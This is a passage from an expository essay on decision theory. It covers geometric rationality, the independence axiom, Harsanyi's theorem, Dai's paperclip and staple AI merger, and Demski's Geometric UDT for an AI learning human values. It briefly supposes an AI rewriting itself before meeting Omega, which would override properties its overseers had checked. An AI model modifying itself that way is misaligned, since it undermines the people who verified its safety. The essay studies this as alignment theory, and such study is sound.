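The couple could instead keep consequentialism and plan around their future selves. They would foresee that, without the job, they would choose Boston, so they would treat the plan with Atlanta as unavailable. This protects them from the broker but leaves them with 0.368 when 0.437 was possible. They would also pay for a contract that forced them to go to Atlanta. Thornley, commenting on the post, pointed out that this is a money pump on the usual definition, because the couple would pay for something they could have had for free.

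He also objected to resolute choice, drawing on Gustafsson. If the couple prefers Boston when the time comes to move to Atlanta, it acts against its own preferences by moving. If it doesn't, its preferences have changed, and that doesn't defend the ones it started with. *On The Independence Axiom* replies that investors who maximize long-run growth only ever had preferences about the whole course of events, and that those preferences stay the same throughout.

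The reply also works for Alice and Bob, but it changes what their ranking means. They prefer the plan "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta" both before and after the bad news, so they can't also prefer Boston to Atlanta whenever those are the only two cities left. They prefer Boston to Atlanta only if California was never a possibility.

Garrabrant thinks this shows a flaw in the usual arguments for expected utility. In a 2022 comment he wrote that every such argument he knew assumes that, once you observe something, you stop caring about the worlds where you observed something else. But an updateless agent can still satisfy independence at the level of policies, by giving each complete policy an expected utility and following the policy with the highest one. So updatelessness protects the couple from the broker, but it doesn't give them a reason to multiply their scores, which Garrabrant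 justifies on grounds of fairness.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a fair-minded group can't multiply scores in this way and also satisfy the VNM axioms. His social aggregation theorem assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group respects unanimity. This last condition, named after Vilfredo Pareto, means that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, and if everyone prefers one, the group does too. It follows that the group maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

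We can plot each lottery as a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. The group is indifferent between lotteries that share a point, so its score for a lottery depends only on the point. A mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between them. Since the group maximizes expected utility, its score for the mixture must be the average of its scores for the two lotteries, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture. Only a linear function has this property for every mixture, so the group's score is a constant plus a times Alice's utility plus b times Bob's. Neither a nor b can be negative, because the group respects unanimity.

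No choice of weights reproduces the couple's preferences. If Alice has weight a and Bob has weight 1 − a, Atlanta scores 0.2 + 0.8a and Boston scores 0.6 − 0.2a. When a is below 0.4, Boston scores higher, so it is also the better fallback to California. When a is above 0.4, Atlanta is better in both cases. At exactly 0.4 the two cities tie at 0.52, as does every lottery between them, so the group has no reason to choose the 42 percent lottery over any other. To match Alice and Bob's preferences, a utilitarian would have to raise Alice's weight when Bob's prospects improved.

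*Total utilitarianism is fine* describes the same difference geometrically. The points the couple can reach by drawing lots between the two cities form a straight line. A geometric mean with suitable weights can pick any point on that line, but a weighted sum can't single out a point between its ends. A rule that maximizes the lowest score has more sharply curved contours than the geometric mean, and with suitable weights it can pick any point on any frontier where nobody can gain without someone else losing.

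How strongly the theorem counts against Garrabrant depends on why the group should obey independence. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal to give an AI the goals that humanity would have if it knew and understood more. The post treats the axioms as extremely rudimentary and the wish for an extra term for equality as an untrustworthy intuition. It argues that the intuition should give way if the two conflict, because our sense of how to share out goods doesn't carry over to sharing out utility. But Garrabrant has a reason to doubt group independence in particular, and the theorem can't rebut it because it assumes independence. This is the only one of Harsanyi's premises he has to deny. His rule still respects unanimity in a single decision, because the product rises when everyone's expected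 utility rises.

The version of independence in *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* concerns which of two prospects is better, not which one anybody prefers. Someone could accept it for judgments about what is better overall but deny that two people striking a bargain have to follow it.

Garrabrant asked one critical reader of his post whether Bob can have preferences if the couple can't, and if so, why. The reader answered that only the weighted sum should be called a group's preferences. In the reader's view, anything else is a collective decision rule, which may be useful, but calling it a kind of rationality misleads people into rejecting the VNM axioms for individuals. This reply assumes that an individual's preferences should satisfy the axioms. But Garrabrant thinks people can treat their own conflicting desires the way Alice and Bob treat each other. If so, an argument that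 works only for individuals must explain what makes a person more unified than a couple.

### Paying Alice to move

The same reader proposed an insurance policy under which, if the California job falls through, Alice and Bob move to Boston and Bob more than makes up for what Alice loses. Both would then be better off than under the agreement to go to Atlanta.

With these scores, Alice may need to compensate Bob rather than the reverse. Suppose they can transfer utility one for one. Atlanta gives them 1.2 in total and Boston only 1.0, so they should go to Atlanta, and Alice should transfer some utility to Bob. If she gives up 0.45, she has 0.55 and he has 0.65, which is better for each of them than Boston. This holds whether or not there was ever a chance of California. If a unit of utility taken from Bob gave Alice two, they should go to Boston instead, again in both cases. Once they can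 transfer utility at a fixed rate, they maximize a sum and no longer violate independence.

Garrabrant agrees with this. He used the example of deciding where to spend the rest of their lives because nobody can easily pay for something that large. His argument therefore applies only where compensation is impossible or wasteful. Such cases are common enough within families, but the argument leaves out many dealings between firms, which can settle in cash.

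### Putting the lost job into the outcome

Another reader wanted to keep independence by describing the outcomes more fully. "Atlanta after losing the California job" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" are different outcomes, so the couple can give them different utilities. If they rank the first above Boston and the second below it, they haven't reversed a preference, because independence applies only when both choices involve the same outcomes.

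Economists have argued over this move since the 1950s because of a puzzle by Maurice Allais. In one choice, people can take a million euros for certain, or a gamble with an 89 percent chance of one million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most take the certain million. In another, they can have an 11 percent chance of one million or a 10 percent chance of five million, and most prefer the chance at five million. The second choice is the first with an 89 percent chance of a million removed from both options, so this combination of preferences violates independence if outcomes are defined only by money. Thornley suggests that people may also count the extra disappointment of getting nothing after passing up a certain million, which makes it a different outcome from getting nothing in the second choice.

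*On The Independence Axiom* objects that if any feature of the context can count as part of the outcome, no behaviour could violate the axiom, so the axiom would forbid nothing. Gustafsson's restriction, that outcomes differ only where it is rational to care about the difference, would answer this objection, but the dispute would then be about what the couple may rationally care about. Benja Fallenstein, who defended expected utility on the same forum, applied this idea to the parent and the car. If the parent cares how the choice was made, then "my daughter got the car by a fair toss" belongs in the description of the outcome.

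The couple's case is harder to redescribe than either of these. Whether Atlanta or Boston is the better fallback depends on how likely the job was, and the preference switches at a probability of one in twelve. The description of the outcome would therefore have to include the job's probability, as in "Atlanta after losing a job that had an 80 percent chance". But the VNM theorem requires preferences over every lottery on the outcomes, including one that gives a 5 percent chance of California and otherwise Atlanta after losing a job that had an 80 percent chance. Nobody could face that lottery, because the job's chance in it is 5 percent. One can still write down a utility function, but its values depend on the probabilities, which expected utility theory was supposed to keep separate.

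### What the loser of the toss is owed

If the job falls through, Bob loses California and doesn't get Boston either. His expected score was 0.84, and he ends up with 0.2. A sympathetic reader of the post found this strange and thought the couple should put more effort into whichever of them had worse luck.

They could do that by multiplying their actual scores in each outcome and averaging the products. Boston would then be the better fallback with or without California, and because the rule averages a score for each outcome, it satisfies independence. But it can violate unanimity. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of the two gets a promotion. Afterwards they can stay where they are, which each scores at 0.5, or move for the sake of the promoted partner, who then gets 0.9 while the other gets 0.25. Before the toss, each expects 0.575 from moving and only 0.5 from staying. Yet staying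 ranks higher under the rule, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and 0.9 × 0.25 is 0.225.

Garrabrant's rule avoids this if they decide before the toss, because the product for moving is then 0.575 × 0.575, or about 0.33, which is more than the 0.25 for staying. If they wait until after the toss, the product for moving is 0.225, so they stay, whoever won. Before the toss, both would expect to do worse this way than if they always moved.

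The promotion example is an instance of a general result about ex-ante prioritarianism, the view that we should work out each person's expected well-being and then give extra weight to whoever has the least. Formally, we maximize the sum of f(E[v_i]), where v_i is person i's well-being and f is an increasing function that flattens out as well-being rises. Garrabrant's rule with equal weights is the version in which f is the logarithm. For every such f, there is a similar pair of choices in which following the rule at each step lowers everyone's expected well-being. Philosophers call this a violation of the sequential ex-ante Pareto principle.

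An updateless couple avoids the problem by choosing a plan before the toss and keeping to it. Defenders of this solution must then explain why the calculation should begin with the toss rather than with the application for promotion, or years earlier. Suppose Alice once had an excellent chance of getting a job she would have loved, but didn't get it. If the couple counts that chance, Alice has already had her share of good prospects, and it may be Bob's turn. Garrabrant's version makes the difficulty worse because he allows the couple to follow a plan they never made but would have made if they had thought about the question in time.

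Starting from each person's first decision doesn't work either. If the coin toss determines whether Alice or Bob decides where to live, and neither has faced a choice before, either one would begin their calculations after the toss and stay put. Starting from the beginning of time would give everyone the same reference point, but in some possible histories Alice or Bob was never born, and it isn't clear that a person has any level of well-being in a world where they don't exist.

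Another objection is that, once the coin has landed, the updateless couple knowingly takes from the worse-off partner to benefit the better-off one. This is a serious problem for someone who adopted the rule to help the worse off. It is less serious for Garrabrant, who bases the rule on bargaining, because two people can fairly agree to a gamble and then hold the loser to it. But he also has to choose a starting point, and he has not said how to do so for a couple that never actually agreed on anything.

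### Two AIs that won't merge

Dai (2008) described a version of the coin-flip problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, long before Garrabrant's posts. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting a ruinous war or taking half the universe each.

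An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants staples might build a successor that maximizes the sum of their utilities, and hand everything over to it. Suppose the successor would succeed with paperclips 90 percent of the time and with staples 80 percent. It would then always make paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. Both AIs could accept a successor that pursued each goal with probability one half, giving them a 45 percent and a 40 percent chance of success. But no expected utility maximizer strictly prefers that mixture to both always making paperclips and always making staples. Dai concluded that we shouldn't expect AIs to stick to the standard theory, which seemed to him designed for individuals rather than groups.

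Garrabrant's rule gives the even split. If neither AI gets anything without a deal, the product of their chances is 0.9q × 0.8(1 − q), which is highest at q = ½ whatever the two success rates are. The split would change if one of them expected to win a war. An AI with a 30 percent chance of victory would want at least that chance of success from a merger, and Nash bargaining accounts for this through the disagreement point.

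A commenter proposed a simpler solution. The two AIs toss a coin that both trust, then build a successor that maximizes the winner's utility function. That successor satisfies all the axioms. The same method works for Alice and Bob's two cities. It also works for any deal that can't be changed to make both sides better off, since every such deal maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. They can agree on the weights and toss a coin to break any ties.

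So the merger example doesn't establish that the resulting agent must violate independence. The parties prefer to toss a coin when they bargain, but the agent they create doesn't inherit that preference. Such a deal is also hard to carry out. The loser of the toss has a strong reason to back out, and the terms must cover everything in advance because the successor won't care about the loser's goals. AIs that could inspect each other's goals and supervise the construction of the successor might manage this. But Alice and Bob will go on living together after the toss, and each can still refuse to go along with the result.

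Tossing a coin helps less in Dai's other example, where the AIs disagree about facts. They find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90 percent sure of the combination, but of a different one. On its own, each would try its guess, with an expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 percent chance, expect only 1.35 from trying it, and leave the safe alone. If they tossed a coin to decide whose beliefs the successor should adopt, each would expect the successor to try the wrong combination about half the time.

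Dietrich (2021) asked when a group can both follow expected utility and revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Under mild conditions, the group has to add up its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and combine their probabilities by logarithmic pooling, which takes a weighted geometric mean and rescales it to sum to 1. If the group used a plain average of its members' probabilities instead, its updates would generally violate Bayes' rule.

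This is worse for the two AIs that made the guesses. Suppose the lock has a million combinations and each AI spreads its remaining 10 percent probability evenly over the others. Pooling with equal weights gives each favoured guess a probability of only about 0.3 percent, because each AI thinks the other's guess is almost certainly wrong and a geometric mean is small whenever one of its factors is tiny. Neither AI would agree to build the successor, even though it would be a model Bayesian.

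Agents in infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for agents too small to model their whole environment, can also prefer to toss a coin, but out of caution rather than fairness. They hold a set of probability distributions and judge each act by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a player wins $100 for guessing the colour of the next ball drawn. Either guess is worth nothing to her, because in the worst case the urn has no balls of that colour. If she lets a fair coin choose her guess, she has a 50% chance of winning whatever is in the urn, so the gamble is worth $50. This assumes that nobody can refill the urn after seeing the coin. Like Alice and Bob, the player violates independence, though she has only one utility function.

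## Can bargaining between hypotheses keep an AI learning human values?

Alice and Bob avoided the broker's trap by being updateless. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) applies this idea to every decision. An agent starts with a prior, its initial probabilities for the ways the world might be. It compares policies, which specify what to do after every possible observation, and follows the one with the highest expected utility under the prior. A policy can respond to evidence, as "take an umbrella if it's raining" does, but the agent never revises the prior it uses to compare policies.

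The counterfactual mugging puzzle shows the appeal of updatelessness. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. An agent that updates will refuse to pay once it sees tails, so it has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand if it expects to meet Omega. People who have checked that an AI is safe would rather it didn't rewrite itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which several updateless agents keep their properties over time.

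Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, has also argued that UDT can fail to learn. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024), Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. The calculation never changes, so UDT pays forever. Demski expects many readers would feel foolish paying by the hundredth week. Strange possibilities in the prior can also cause trouble. Suppose an agent starts out giving a 50 percent chance to Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy matches that of an updating agent. Because of those rewards, it will refuse to pay Omega on Earth, however clear it becomes that it isn't in Lizard World.

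An earlier proposal lets an updateless agent change its prior when it thinks of something new. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) illustrates this with a game of chicken. A driver whose opponent can predict her policy plans never to swerve, expecting the opponent to foresee this and swerve. When the other car keeps coming, it occurs to her that some drivers never swerve. An open-minded agent then considers what prior it should have started with and follows the best policy under that prior. If she loses 10 by crashing and 1 by swerving, she should swerve if her original prior should have given such drivers a probability above 10 percent. But an ordinary opponent who foresees that she will change her mind can keep driving to make her do so. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the best policy under its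 revised prior, and they prefer that it follow the policy.

### Puppies and rainbows

The conflict between UDT and learning matters for AI safety because nobody knows how to write down human values in full, so an advanced AI would probably have to learn them from evidence about people. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) gives an example in which the designers of a superintelligent AI know that humans ultimately value either rainbows or puppies, and consider the two equally likely. Within three seconds of starting up, the AI will have seen enough of humans to know which. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, but a universe full of puppies is worth only 90 if humans value puppies, because puppies are harder to make.

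The table gives the expected utility of four policies under the 50–50 prior. Humans value rainbows in "rainbow world" and puppies in "puppy world".

| Policy | Each hypothesis counts only its own world | Each hypothesis counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Learn: make what humans turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Swap: puppies in rainbow world, rainbows in puppy world | 0 | 95 |

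In the first column, learning wins easily, with ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, so UDT chooses to learn without changing its prior. This version grew out of a comment by a reader called cousin_it on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. cousin_it described two envelopes, one holding $100 and the other leading to a $10,000 loss, and pointed out that an AI using ordinary UDT would work out which was which before opening one, if it had time. Demski restated the point in terms of puppies and rainbows.

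He then answered it with the second column, where, if humans value rainbows, rainbows in puppy world count as much as rainbows in rainbow world. Always making rainbows is worth 200 if humans value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, for an average of 100. A UDT agent therefore makes rainbows even after learning that humans want puppies.

Demski argues that values can sensibly cover a world that isn't real, because one world can contain a great deal of information about another. Someone in rainbow world might run a detailed simulation of puppy world, and mathematics arguably contains descriptions of both. Demski calls values that take account of such things "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to a researcher known as Diffractor. The designers could give hypotheses with such values zero probability, but he thinks human values may be like this. Many people who think slavery is wrong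 also think it would be wrong in a world where everyone approved of it.

A single nosy hypothesis is enough to cause the problem. If the rainbow hypothesis assigns value to outcomes in both worlds and the puppy hypothesis assigns value only to outcomes in its own, always making rainbows still beats learning by 100 to 95.

### The bargain

Demski's solution, Geometric UDT, treats the hypotheses as parties to Nash bargaining. The disagreement point is the policy an updating agent would follow, and the AI chooses the policy π that maximizes the product of the gains over it:

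Π (E[u | h, π] − E[u | h, π₀])

Here h ranges over the hypotheses, π₀ is the updating agent's policy, and E[u | h, π] is the expected utility of π if h is true.

When each hypothesis's utility includes both worlds, learning is worth 100 if humans value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. Always making rainbows changes these to 200 and 0, so the product of the gains is 100 × (−90) = −9,000. Always making puppies gives 0 and 180, with the same product. Mixed policies don't help, because any policy that gains 10 points under the rainbow hypothesis loses 9 under the puppy hypothesis, and vice versa. No policy improves on the disagreement point, so the AI keeps learning. Its expected utility under the original prior is 95 instead of 100.

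Swapping also gives 100 and 90, so the formula ranks it equal to learning. The designers would have to add a rule that breaks ties in favor of the updating policy. A commenter pointed out that they would also have to exclude policies that are worse under both hypotheses, as in other Nash bargains. Otherwise, when each hypothesis counts only its own world, swapping would score (−100) × (−90) = 9,000, and the AI would choose it even though it is the worst policy available.

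In other cases both hypotheses can gain. Suppose rainbows are worth 200 when the AI makes them in puppy world, and puppies are worth 180 when it makes them in rainbow world, while the other values stay the same.

| Policy | Worth if humans value rainbows | Worth if humans value puppies | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Swap | 200 | 180 | 9,000 |
| Always make rainbows | 300 | 0 | −18,000 |
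| Always make puppies | 0 | 270 | −18,000 |

The AI now fills the universe with rainbows if it discovers that humans love puppies, because it would have made puppies if they had loved rainbows. Under the puppy hypothesis this is an excellent trade, even though the humans in puppy world will never see the puppies. Geometric UDT guarantees that each hypothesis does at least as well as it would with an updating AI, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI will make what the evidence indicates people want. If the humans care only about puppies in their own world, and the designers left that possibility out of the prior, the trade gives them nothing they value.

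### A fair prior

At even odds, ordinary UDT would also swap, since swapping has an expected utility of 190 and always making rainbows has 150. If the designers are instead 80 percent sure that humans value rainbows, geometric UDT still swaps, but ordinary UDT always makes rainbows because that has an expected utility of 240, compared with 196 for swapping.

Demski also suggests weighting the hypotheses by their probabilities. If the AI raises each hypothesis's gain to the power of that hypothesis's probability, as in Garrabrant's formula, and can divide the universe as it likes, it makes only rainbows in puppy world, and one fifth rainbows and four fifths puppies in rainbow world. This policy is worth 220 if humans value rainbows and 144 if they value puppies.

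Although the method multiplies scores as Alice and Bob do, the policy it selects is consistent with the VNM axioms. *Geometric UDT* calls the method's connection to geometric rationality "a bit weak" for this reason. The chosen policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy does better under one hypothesis without doing worse under another. Like the deals between the paperclip and staple AIs, any such policy maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Here the parties are hypotheses, so we can rescale the weights to sum to 1 and read them as probabilities, which makes the weighted sum an expected utility under a different prior.

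Demski calls the new prior "fair" and the designers' actual one "honest". In the 80 percent example without the extra weighting, swapping maximizes expected utility under any prior that gives the rainbow hypothesis between about 31 and 64 percent. In the earlier case, where neither hypothesis could gain, learning is optimal under only one prior, which gives the rainbow hypothesis 9/19, or about 47 percent. All four policies tie under that fair prior, so maximizing expected utility doesn't single out learning, just as no weighted sum could single out Alice and Bob's 42 percent lottery.

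### Dividing the prior

The result depends on how the designers divide the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, Geometric UDT won't pay Omega, because paying can only leave the tails hypothesis worse off than it would be with an updating agent, which would keep its $100. If a single hypothesis covers both results of the toss, the AI pays, because within a hypothesis it maximizes expected utility as UDT does. This is probably what we want for coins, but for human values we want separate hypotheses. Demski gives no general rule for telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart, and Garrabrant had the same trouble deciding which of an agent's parts should get their own factor. Weighting by probability makes the result less sensitive to the division.

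In the 2024 post, Demski tried a different disagreement point, with $0 on both heads and tails. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an agent with $500 that Omega will approach five times about the same toss. If the agent pays twice, it ends up with $20,500 on heads or $300 on tails, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times lowers the product to 6.1 million, so the agent stops at two. For an agent that values money linearly, stopping at two is optimal only if its prior gives heads a probability of 1/101, although the coin is fair.

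Opposed hypotheses cause another problem. Suppose the designers add two hypotheses to the example in which swapping helps, one that humans love music wherever it is and one that they hate it to exactly the same degree. Any policy that improves matters under one makes them worse under the other, so both gains must be zero. The product for swapping becomes 100 × 90 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for learning. Demski confirmed to a commenter that one such pair spoils the whole bargain. He expects the extreme case, where every hypothesis has an exact opposite, to be common with machine learning methods. No policy could then improve matters under one hypothesis without making them worse under another. He suggests requiring agreement only from a "winning coalition" that almost certainly includes human values, but doesn't say how to choose it.

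Lizard World would also block bargains. The lizards reward an agent for following the updating policy, which is the disagreement point, so any other policy scores worse under their hypothesis. In all these cases the AI can fall back on updating, so it still learns what humans value. But it loses the advantages of being updateless, including protection against wanting to rewrite itself.

### Why not just make rainbows?

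One commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought that, when both hypotheses count both worlds, the AI should always make rainbows. If neither set of values depends on which world is real, finding out is pointless, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. The commenter suspected that this seems wrong only because real people want the AI to follow a good process for working out their values. In that case, the designers should have built the AI to follow that process instead of giving it a 50–50 prior.

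Demski agreed that the AI should make rainbows if an even mixture is the best description of what people want. But if the 50–50 split expresses people's ignorance of their true values, he wants a guarantee that holds whatever those values are. He compared this to frequentist statistics, which seeks methods that work whatever the true quantity is. He wrote that "you know Geometric UDT is better according to your true values".

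That is true only in comparison with an updating AI, and even then it may be a tie. Learning scores 100 if humans value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies, while always making rainbows scores 200 and 0. So the guarantee is a kind of insurance that lowers expected utility by 5 points. A designer who fully trusted the numbers in the table would have no reason to choose it.

The two hypotheses' utilities have no common scale, though, which is a good reason to distrust the numbers. If the designers had rated a universe of puppies at 110 instead of 90, UDT would always have made puppies. Geometric UDT learns in either case, because rescaling one party's utilities doesn't affect a Nash bargain.

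### What the AI must be like

Geometric UDT requires a very coherent agent. The AI needs a single prior, already divided into hypotheses, and a complete utility function for each hypothesis. It has to calculate the expected utility of every policy under every hypothesis, choose one policy, and keep to it even if that means making rainbows for people it knows love puppies. Demski has no result for an AI that does this only approximately or sometimes abandons the policy.

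The guarantee also assumes that human values are among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a utility function, but the woman who can't rank her wedding album against a Fabergé egg doesn't have a utility function. So no hypothesis would describe what she wants, however much the AI learned about her.

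## When does an agent with incomplete preferences behave like a committee or a market?

Several utility functions together might describe the owner of the wedding album, even though no single one does. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* illustrates this with an agent that has four possible pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. The agent likes plain cheese least and both toppings most, but it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni.

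An indifferent agent would make either swap if it were free. This agent makes neither, so no utility function fits its preferences. If mushroom has a higher utility than pepperoni, the function wrongly predicts that the agent will trade pepperoni for mushroom. If mushroom has a lower utility, the function wrongly predicts the reverse trade. If the utilities are equal, it wrongly predicts that the agent will be willing to make either trade.

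A single utility function can at best agree with the preferences the agent does have. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. One example gives cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3, and another swaps the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom. Either would be reasonable if the agent had a preference between the toppings that we hadn't discovered yet. But if the agent prefers to keep whichever topping it has, each function gets one of the two trades between them wrong.

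### Two members with a veto

Wentworth's committee of two gets both trades right. One member gives a pizza 1 point if it has pepperoni and 0 if it doesn't, and the other scores mushrooms the same way. A member vetoes a swap only if its own score would fall. The grid below lists the pepperoni member's score first.

| | No pepperoni | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Mushroom (0, 1) | Both (1, 1) |
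| No mushrooms | Cheese (0, 0) | Pepperoni (1, 0) |

The committee will move right or up on this grid, but never left or down. Going from pepperoni to mushroom means moving left as well as up, so the pepperoni member blocks it. The mushroom member blocks the reverse. By contrast, the committee is indifferent between two cheese pizzas in different boxes, because switching changes neither member's score.

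If the number of states is finite, we can build a committee to match any preferences without cycles, as Wentworth claimed. We draw an arrow from each state to every state the agent would trade it for. Since there are no cycles, we can list the states so that every arrow points forward, and use each state's place in the list as one member's score. That member never objects to a trade the agent wants.

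We also need members to block the trades the agent doesn't want. No path of arrows leads from pepperoni to mushroom, so we can add an arrow from mushroom to pepperoni without creating a cycle. Sorting the states again gives a member that ranks pepperoni higher and blocks the swap to mushroom. Adding the opposite arrow instead gives a member that blocks the reverse swap. If we repeat this for every unranked pair, the committee makes exactly the trades the agent would make.

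This method often produces more members than necessary. The smallest number that works is called the order dimension of the graph. It is one for a complete ranking and two for the four pizzas. With ten toppings there are 1,024 possible pizzas, and ten members are enough, one for each topping.

Nine members would be too few. Some member has to block a swap from a pizza with only garlic to one with everything except garlic. If the same member also blocked a swap from only onion to everything except onion, it would rank only garlic above everything except garlic, and only onion above everything except onion. But it must also rank everything except garlic at least as high as only onion, and everything except onion at least as high as only garlic. These rankings would form a cycle, so each topping needs its own blocker.

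The same argument applies to a menu of just 20 pizzas, ten with one topping and ten with all but one. The committee again needs ten members, so it is hardly simpler than a list of the agent's preferences. One reader pointed out that the number of possible states of the world grows exponentially with the number of atoms, so an agent whose committee grew at this rate would need more subagents than there are atoms. Another replied that human preferences probably have a structure that keeps the number of subagents down, as separate toppings do.

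### A market with no utility function

Committees can also represent preferences that depend on history. Wentworth handles these by splitting states, as he split New York according to the traveller's route. His main example is a financial market, where outsiders can see prices and total holdings but not how wealth is distributed among the traders.

Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, recounts an argument with Wentworth about a market for peppers and mushrooms. The market has two traders, whom we can call Petra and Milo. With the utilities Soares gives them, Petra spends two thirds of her wealth on peppers and one third on mushrooms, and Milo does the reverse. Suppose they own 12 peppers and 12 mushrooms in total and have finished trading with each other.

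| | Petra's holdings | Milo's holdings | Price of a mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petra has 80% of the wealth | 10.7 peppers, 8 mushrooms | 1.3 peppers, 4 mushrooms | 0.67 peppers |
| Milo has 80% of the wealth | 4 peppers, 1.3 mushrooms | 8 peppers, 10.7 mushrooms | 1.5 peppers |

An outsider offers the market one pepper for one mushroom. If Petra is rich, the market accepts, but if Milo is rich, it refuses and would accept the opposite trade. The totals are the same in both cases, so no utility function over the totals can explain both decisions.

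Still, nobody can exploit this market. Neither trader accepts a loss, and they have already made every trade that helps them both, so no series of deals can leave the pair with less of both goods. Wentworth expects many systems to be like this. Evolution and competition select against systems that lose resources by going in circles, but usually not against systems whose preferences depend on their history.

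A market's history can change its distribution of wealth, for example through bets. After a day's betting, the Kelly bettors Dana and Erik still have $200 between them, but the split depends on whether it rained. If they keep their forecasts, they will price the next day's rain ticket at 59 cents after rain and 50 cents after a dry day. A trade that only moved wealth from one trader to the other would never happen, because the loser would object. The market therefore doesn't rank different distributions of wealth, just as the pizza agent doesn't rank pepperoni and mushroom.

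Soares answered that totals are the wrong outcomes to consider, because a market can have preferences about who holds what. Wentworth replied that those preferences would still be incomplete. The market would refuse a deal in which the first trader loses one pepper and the second gains two mushrooms, and it would also refuse a deal in which the first gains three peppers and the second loses two mushrooms. Together, the two deals would have given the first trader two more peppers and left the second with the same goods as before. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth later withdrew part of his argument because of missed gains like this.

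Wentworth connects his claim about markets to what economists call the nonexistence of a representative agent, but the economists' results are narrower. If Petra always had 80 percent of the wealth, the pair would behave like a single shopper with a utility function who spends 60 percent on peppers and 40 percent on mushrooms. If Milo always had 80 percent, the shopper would have a different utility function. *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018) summarizes work by W. M. Gorman, who asked when one shopper could stand in for a group under every distribution of income. This requires everyone to spend an extra dollar in the same way. Petra and Milo don't meet that condition, because Petra would spend 67 cents of the dollar on peppers and Milo would spend 33.

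Jackson and Yariv ask whether a group's average utility can belong to the same family of functions as its members' utilities. Suppose two people share a reward, and each has a constant relative risk aversion, which measures how much someone dislikes risking a given share of what they have. It is 0.2 for one person and 0.8 for the other. If we weight them equally, their average utility has a relative risk aversion of 0.5 when the reward is 1 and about 0.24 when it is 100, so it falls outside the family of functions with constant relative risk aversion. But the average is still a utility function, so this kind of result doesn't show that a group has none.

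### Adding lotteries

Wentworth conjectured that, when outcomes are uncertain, a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers could represent any system that nobody can exploit. He hadn't started on a proof.

Economists had studied a related question for decades. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for agents that leave some lotteries unranked. An Aumann utility, as economists now use the term, gives X a higher expected utility than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y, but a higher expected utility doesn't imply a preference. It is Wentworth's weak utility function extended to lotteries. One of the paper's theorems was false as stated. In a 1964 correction, Aumann showed that it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or if a stronger continuity condition replaces the original one.

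Later economists used a whole set of utility functions to capture the missing preferences as well. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that such a set exists for a broad class of outcomes. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the result for a finite number of outcomes. If an agent satisfies transitivity, independence and a slightly strengthened continuity axiom, there is a set U of utility functions such that

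X ≽ Y exactly when E_X[u] ≥ E_Y[u] for every u in U

Here X ≽ Y means the agent likes X at least as much as Y. This is the veto rule again, with expected utilities in place of scores. A single utility function is enough only if the preferences are complete.

The proof treats a swap as a list of changes in probability. Swapping a certain pepperoni pizza for a coin flip between pepperoni and mushroom lowers the probability of pepperoni by ½ and raises that of mushroom by ½. Independence implies that whether the agent accepts a swap depends only on these changes, and that scaling them all up or down makes no difference. Transitivity implies that an agent that accepts two swaps also accepts their sum. The acceptable changes form a cone with its tip at "no change", and continuity makes the cone include its surface. We can carve out any such cone with flat cuts through the tip. Each cut corresponds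 to a committee member who objects to every change on the far side.

When outcomes are certain, a finite number of states requires only a finite number of committee members, but lotteries over those states can require infinitely many. With four or more outcomes, the cone can be round, and a round cone needs infinitely many flat cuts. Danan and colleagues mention an extra finiteness axiom that rules out round cones.

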